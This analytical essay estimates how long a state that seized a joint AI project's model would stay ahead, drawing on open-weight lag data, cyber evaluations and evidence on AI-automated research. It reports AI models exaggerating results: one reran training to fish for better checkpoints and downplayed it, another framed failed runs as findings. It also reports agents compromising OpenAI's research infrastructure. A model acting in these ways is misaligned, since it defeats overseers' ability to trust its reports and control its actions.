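Epoch AI's data include ten record-setting models from September 2024 to February 2026. Across all ten, the median time to catch up was about three and a half months for another developer and about seven months for an open-weight model. Small errors in the scores can change the time measured for a single record by months. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3's score four months before Gemini 3 Pro passed o3.

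The first column is more relevant if the host is small, because its partners could soon buy access to an equally good model from a company. If the US were the host, most companies selling that access would be under its jurisdiction, and the export order of June 2026 showed how fast it can cut foreigners off. Its partners could then count only on models they could download or build, so the second column is more relevant to them.

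### How much the date matters

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

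These figures measure the lag when an open-weight model is released, which is when the lag is shortest. On 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waits between releases.

A single release can also close most of the gap. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index in October, against 58 for the best closed model. The gap had previously been 12 points. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than a week after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. A host can't know in advance whether the next open-weight release is two weeks or six months away, so planning around the average would be unwise.

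The partners' lag also depends on which substitute they choose. K3.1 Pro is Chinese, and a US ally might refuse to use it for sensitive work. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about twice the lag of K3.1 Pro.

### Cyber skills and private tests

A host that seized a model for its military value would care more about a few abilities than about an average of many. Hacking is the best studied of these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months.

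The lower figure comes from the short tasks, on which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but a long attack is closer to how a host would want to use the model.

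AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and it warned that open-weight models might not repeat them as quickly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) applied a version of the ECI built for cyber skills to the newer GLM-5.3. Its result is at the upper end of AISI's later range, but the two used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

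Some developers deliberately limit their models' hacking skill. Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If more developers did this, a host could keep its lead in hacking long after losing it in everything else. But Z.ai took much less care with GLM-5.3, and one capable open-weight model is enough to end the exclusive period.

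The choice of test makes an even bigger difference than the choice of skill. One way to measure the lag is to start a clock whenever a closed model first passes a given score on a benchmark and stop it when an open-weight model does. Across 17 benchmarks, this gives four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do so more aggressively. (Part of the difference may come from the testing itself. To keep the questions private, some testers avoid the developer's own service and run open-weight models through outside companies, which sometimes install them badly.)

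The private tests are probably the better guide, because a host would want to use the model on problems no developer had prepared for. They suggest the seven-month median is, if anything, too low.

A model that leads overall can also trail in a particular subject. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the ECI with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was 3 points ahead in software engineering. A host that seized Astra to write software would have had no exclusive period.

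### How far a frozen model falls behind

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A host that never improved its seized model would fall behind the best models by 14 points a year.

Progress may have sped up further. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about 6 points above the trend. The record in June was 162, set by Claude Fable 5, so the frontier rose 11 to 12 points in five months, about twice the usual rate. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. The table shows both rates.

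| Time since the seizure | Points behind at 14 a year | Points behind at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 12 months | 14 | 28 |
| 24 months | 28 | 56 |

For scale, GPT-5 and Kimi K3 are 7 points apart, o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) are 14 points apart, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) are 28 points apart.

The host doesn't have to keep using the seized model, however. If open-weight models stay 8 points behind the frontier and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, they catch up with the seized model after about seven months, which agrees with the median wait in the release data. They are 6 points ahead of it after a year and 20 points ahead after two. The host would presumably have switched to a free open-weight model long before then, so after two years it would be about 8 points behind the frontier, like everyone else who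 relied on open weights, rather than 28.

This limits the host's losses, but also the value of the seizure. Once a downloadable model would serve the host better, it gains nothing more from the stolen weights.

Selling access to the model would probably become unprofitable even sooner. Data on how fast customers leave older models are scarce, but prices give a rough indication. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run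 on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a market in which many people still pay for the most capable model, but the cost of a task falls enormously once an openly licensed model can do it. The host could therefore charge some customers high prices during the exclusive period, but afterward many other companies would offer the same thing cheaply.

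### Why a seizure might give a longer lead

All of these lags come from a market where companies sell access to their best models and several developers compete closely. A host might not sell access to its best models or compete closely with other developers.

Access matters because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A host that kept the seized model secret would give rivals no answers to learn from. Observers disagree about how much this would slow them down. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers went more than two months without a major flagship release after Anthropic and others strengthened their defences against distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that some observers concluded that distillation was the only reason Chinese models had come so close. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro,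 which 佘 considers a clear counterexample.

It is a fairly weak one because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which Moonshot released before the quiet months, so the model could still contain whatever K3 had learned from closed models. Moonshot says that K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. Neither side has measured how much of the catching up is due to distillation, so it is hard to say whether secrecy would add weeks or years to a lead.

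Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of whether restricting access to a model prolongs its developer's lead. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, it limited access to trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". So restricting access didn't give Anthropic an unusually long lead. But GPT-5.5 also came out in April, with a similar jump in hacking ability, and rivals could have learned from that instead. Rivals wouldn't have that alternative if the host held the only model at that level.

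Unreleased models could also lengthen the lead. The published lags are measured from a closed model's release, but its developer has already had it for some time by then. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A host that took over a laboratory would get its unreleased model too. If the project had finished that model three months before its planned release, a seven-month lead over open-weight models would become ten months. The lead over other laboratories might not grow at all, since they have unreleased models of their own.

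The greatest uncertainty is about rivals. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top ECI score, and Google was closer to them than it had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Under Forethought's proposal, by contrast, the joint project would have a monopoly. The partners would have stopped training frontier models, so they would have to rebuild research teams and find chips before they could begin to catch up. Developers outside the agreement, most likely Chinese ones, would still be working. Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models today. But these outside developers would have fewer frontier models to learn from, and the project might have increased its lead over them by pooling its members' money and researchers.

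The distribution of computing power makes this worse if the host is the US. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Without the chips that MacAskill would put abroad, the partners would have very little to train a rival model on. If a smaller country seized the site on its territory, the US would still have most of the world's chips and could probably catch up within months.

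Ordinary competitors have to guess how the best model was made, whereas the partners' researchers would go home knowing which methods worked and which experiments failed. The partners would have lost the files and perhaps the training data, but they could avoid many of the mistakes that slow frontier research. With enough chips, they might well close the host's lead faster than any outsider has closed one so far.

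These considerations suggest a rough guess of three to seven months for the exclusive period of a small host with strong rivals, and one to two years for the US if it seized a project with a real monopoly. In the stay-or-seize rule, a two-year exclusive period raises the share a patient host needs from 5.7% to 18%. These figures assume that the others keep advancing at about today's pace and that the host doesn't use the model to build a better one.

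### What an outdated model can still do

A model that has lost its lead can still be useful. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier in hacking, yet in an offline test by Epoch AI it broke into six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. To do this, it studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users hadn't yet received. Bogaart and colleagues describe web pages it built that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers couldn't repeat the break-ins with Chrome.

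How long such an ability stays useful depends on what the other side does. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once they fix a vulnerability, an attacker with an older model can no longer use it. A host that relied on an ageing model for cyberattacks would therefore find its targets harder to attack over time, even though the model had not got worse. The same is true of financial trading and of any military use in which the enemy also has AI.

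Other work, such as translating tax records, answering letters from citizens or checking building plans, involves no opponent, so a model that can do it now will do it just as well in five years. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation, where being the best matters less than being good enough and cheap. Index scores are also an imperfect guide to usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A few points' difference in score may matter little to an office that has to check the model's output anyway.

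But these lasting uses do little to make seizure attractive. If a host could have downloaded an equally good model seven months later, the seizure only let it start using one for tax records and letters seven months earlier. It keeps a larger gain only if it uses those months to do something that newer models wouldn't undo. A government might copy secrets from foreign networks before anyone fixed the flaws that let it in, identify and arrest its opponents, or finish designing a weapon.

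## Experiments and forecasts: could a seized system keep itself up to date?

A seized AI model, unlike a seized oil field, might do some of the work of the experts who left. The host could then keep improving the model, and the host's lead would last longer than leads do in ordinary competition.

How much longer depends on how fast the host's research goes compared with everyone else's. Suppose the host starts seven months ahead. If it does no research, the others catch up in seven months. If it works at half their speed, they gain half a month on it every month and catch up in 14 months. At 80% of their speed, the others need almost three years. If the host matches their speed, they never catch up, and if it is faster, its lead grows. Under the stay-or-seize rule, a patient host needs 5.7% of the benefits to stay in when the exclusive period is seven months, but about 25% when it is almost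 three years.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Improving an AI model requires writing code, but also judging which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Researchers call this judgement "research taste", and it may be the hardest thing to replace when foreign staff leave. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it on eight tasks, including choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also published an example task that they didn't use in the test, in which the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages. A better choice makes a small model trained on those tokens better at predicting clean text.

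Each participant, human or AI, had 40 hours of computing on one H100, an older Nvidia accelerator. Participants didn't write the experiments' code. They described each experiment in words to a coding agent, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the score. The coding agent was always based on Claude Opus 4.8, so a participant who was merely a better programmer gained nothing. (Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it designed the experiments and wrote the code itself, so the division of labour probably didn't hold the models back.)

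Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared every model with the best human attempt at each task. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

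The experts in TasteVal had to design and interpret their experiments without AI. Researchers who left a seized facility would go home and use AI in their work, so the host needs to know how AI alone compares with people who have AI. TasteVal doesn't measure that, so its results don't establish that a host with Opus 5.5 would lose little if its experts left, even though they seem to suggest it.

The multiplier also gives a model credit for reaching the expert's score sooner, but not for exceeding it. Final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Participants could also always see how well they were doing, which is rare in frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell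 as much, the model would be about level with experts who could see their scores.

Originality is harder to judge. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. But the experts' solutions had no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

### What the laboratories report

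Frontier AI companies now delegate much of their research to AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

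OpenAI's staff still set the priorities for this work and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more recent OpenAI figures, in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. A host would need that kind of coding whenever it changed its chips or its serving software.

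The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, using internal data and interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly to AI that helps researchers. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached the point where a system designs its own successor.

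These figures measure how much AI adds to a staff of researchers, not how much would remain if the researchers left. A laboratory that doubles its speed with AI might keep most of that speed without its people, or lose nearly all of it because nobody is left to notice mistakes. The result also depends on who stays, and in the US most of the team might.

AI has done original research alone or nearly alone in mathematics. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. This is strong evidence that models can have good ideas. But a proof can be checked on paper or by a program, while an idea for training a better model has to be tried on chips, and small trials can mislead.

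### Where AI researchers still fail

None of the six models that Hong tested in November 2026 met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Mantell and Stewart explain that in an earlier round, in October, six models each tried 11 tasks once, without help and with about as much background as a new employee. The best closed models were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

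Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced colleague would probably have caught this in a few minutes, but the model needed one to check its work.

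Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent a training method from scratch. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a technique that would improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. This fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 got no real improvement. It repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its own words, and its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing.

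Newer models that had probably read the paper during training also failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as finding them. This matters for a host because the seized facility's records may contain many good ideas that the departed researchers hadn't finished.

Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton ran an even more open-ended test. They gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors to grade what it wrote. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but the authors gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news article. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, reviewed its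 own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing unused. Some experts thought tighter controls around the model would have fixed some of these problems. Two papers are also a very small sample.

Most of these tests used models that are months old, and nobody has agreed to set up a joint project yet. By the time a host had something to seize, its model would be much better at research than Opus 5.5. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". The failures are therefore good evidence about a seizure this winter but rather weak evidence about one in 2029.

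### What a fixed stock of chips allows

Even a perfect AI researcher needs chips, both to run on and to run experiments. The experiments start small, and larger ones then test whether a promising idea still works at scale. Training the new model can then occupy much of a site for months. Throughout this time, the host's army and ministries also need chips to use the current model, since the host presumably seized the facility for that purpose.

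A site with 100,000 chips could easily run small experiments. It has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, enough for 60,000 experiments the size of a full TasteVal attempt or 800 the size of Epoch AI's attempt to invent a training method. But if a serious test of a new design takes 10,000 chips for a month, the site could run only 120 a year, even if it did nothing else, so the host's AI would have far more ideas than it could test properly.

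The partners have the same problem, but they can buy more chips. Suppose the host seizes half of the project's chips and receives no new ones, while the partners keep the other half and double their stock every year. Suppose also that both sides start with equally good researchers and AI, and that the host's research speed, relative to the partners', falls in proportion to its share of the chips. The table measures leads in months of the partners' progress.

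| Years after the seizure | Partners' chips for each host chip | Host's research speed relative to partners' | Host's lead if both began with the same model | Host's lead if it began 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 7 months |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | −3 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | −11 months | −4 months |
| 3 | 8 | 13% | −21 months | −14 months |

The host's seven-month lead lasts about 18 months, or about 11 if losing its foreign researchers also halves its speed from the start. The example favors the host by ignoring worn-out chips, but it may exaggerate how much having fewer chips slows the host down. If research speed rises only with the square root of the number of chips, the lead lasts about two years.

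If a small host's research began at half the partners' speed, the earlier guess of three to seven months might become five to eleven. The US differs because most of the world's AI chips are already there. Its partners would struggle to double their stock, and an embargo on new chips might take years to cancel the US advantage. If the US also kept most of the researchers, it could hold a lead over its former partners for longer than one to two years, though probably not over China.

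### Could better software replace the missing chips?

The host wouldn't need new chips if its AI could get enough extra performance from the old ones. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

Whether software progress speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it does each month. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With r at 2 and a first doubling of six months, the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. With r at 0.7 and the same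 first doubling, the next two take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress fades unless someone adds chips.

With r at 2, a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in software efficiency. After 18 months the host's software would be about 64 times as efficient as at the start. The software of a rival on the same path with the same number of chips, but seven months behind, would be four to five times as efficient. The rival would still be only seven months behind, but the host could do a great deal to it in that time, so a short exclusive period could produce a lasting gain. However, if the partners have their own copy of the model and more chips, the explosion favours them.

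The main reply is that research needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips however clever the researcher is. In a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026), which Jaffe and Sherburn discuss, AI can keep algorithmic progress going by itself only if each extra ECI point increases research effort by roughly 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, but they left out improvements in research taste.

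Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it has the same effect as adding chips. On TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this to the model, progress sustained itself under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only under the more favourable assumptions. In that case, it did not sustain itself under any of the assumptions once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

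Jaffe and Sherburn also put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, the chance that better research taste alone would set off an intelligence explosion was 51%. Adding the trend raised it to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the results depend on a trend from single-chip experiments also holding for the huge clusters used in frontier research.

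Kapoor's team expects much less. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team accepts that AI could speed up narrow work with measurable results, such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this would lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. OpenAI, whose view is somewhere in between, reports a real acceleration but also says computing power limits progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks disappear.

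The compute objection is stronger against a host than against an ordinary laboratory. A company that runs short of chips for experiments can order more, while a host under embargo would have to rely on software, which might not be enough. The host's better model would help for a while. Suppose the partners have no copy and use an open-weight model 8 ECI points behind. If every 4.6 points doubles what an AI gets out of each chip, the host's AI gets 3.3 times as much as the partners' AI. Partners who double their stock of chips every year would need 21 months to make up for that, if the gap between the models stays the same. At the rate before December 2025, when a doubling took 15.7 points, they would need only six months.

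### Supervising the seized model

A host that relied on AI for its research would also have to check that the AI was doing what it was told. OpenAI had trouble with this in July 2026 even with its full staff, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. People who knew the systems had to find the problem, decide what to stop and test the repairs.

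OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A host that had just lost part of its safety team should be even more worried than the company that built the models.

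Seizure makes the problem worse. Because people had left, the host would give the AI more of the research and have fewer people to read the results. The host would also be in a hurry, since every week spent on checks would use up part of its short exclusive period. And it might be retraining the model's loyalties at the same time.

Bad supervision could also waste the lead without anyone noticing. When Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, the models exaggerated their results, so Owen and Bye had to check each result. A host that couldn't do this might wrongly believe for months that its research was going well. TasteVal is more hopeful, because an AI auditor found no cheating in the final solutions of the leading models. But Jaffe and Sherburn had carefully designed the prompts and tasks to prevent cheating, which also takes skill.

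A host could slow down, use the seized model only for research that its remaining staff could check, and accept a shorter lead. Or it could let the AI work largely unsupervised and risk losing control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the partners. This choice ought to deter a careful leader, but it won't deter one who thinks the safety staff were exaggerating, and a leader like that is probably more likely to order a seizure.

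### Results that would change the estimate

The most useful experiment would compare AI working alone with researchers who use the same AI, on whole projects and with the same chips. If AI alone made nearly as much progress, the loss of foreign staff would hardly matter, and a host's lead would depend mostly on chips. Until someone runs that experiment, a repeat of Epoch AI's test is a reasonable substitute. A model that matched the human paper without having seen it, and reported its results honestly, would be a good reason to expect longer exclusive periods. A sharp fall in how often OpenAI's staff have to step in during long tasks would be another. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each. Rising scores for deciding what to work on would matter more here than rising scores for writing code.

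Evidence about chips could move the estimate just as far. OpenAI has published how much its computing for some kinds of training fell during the restrictions of July and August. If it also published how much progress it lost, outsiders could begin to judge whether better software makes up for missing hardware. A small loss would support the fast view and make a seizure more tempting, even for a host that expected an embargo. If progress fell about as much as computing did, a host without new chips could expect to lose its lead within a year or two, however good its AI researchers were.
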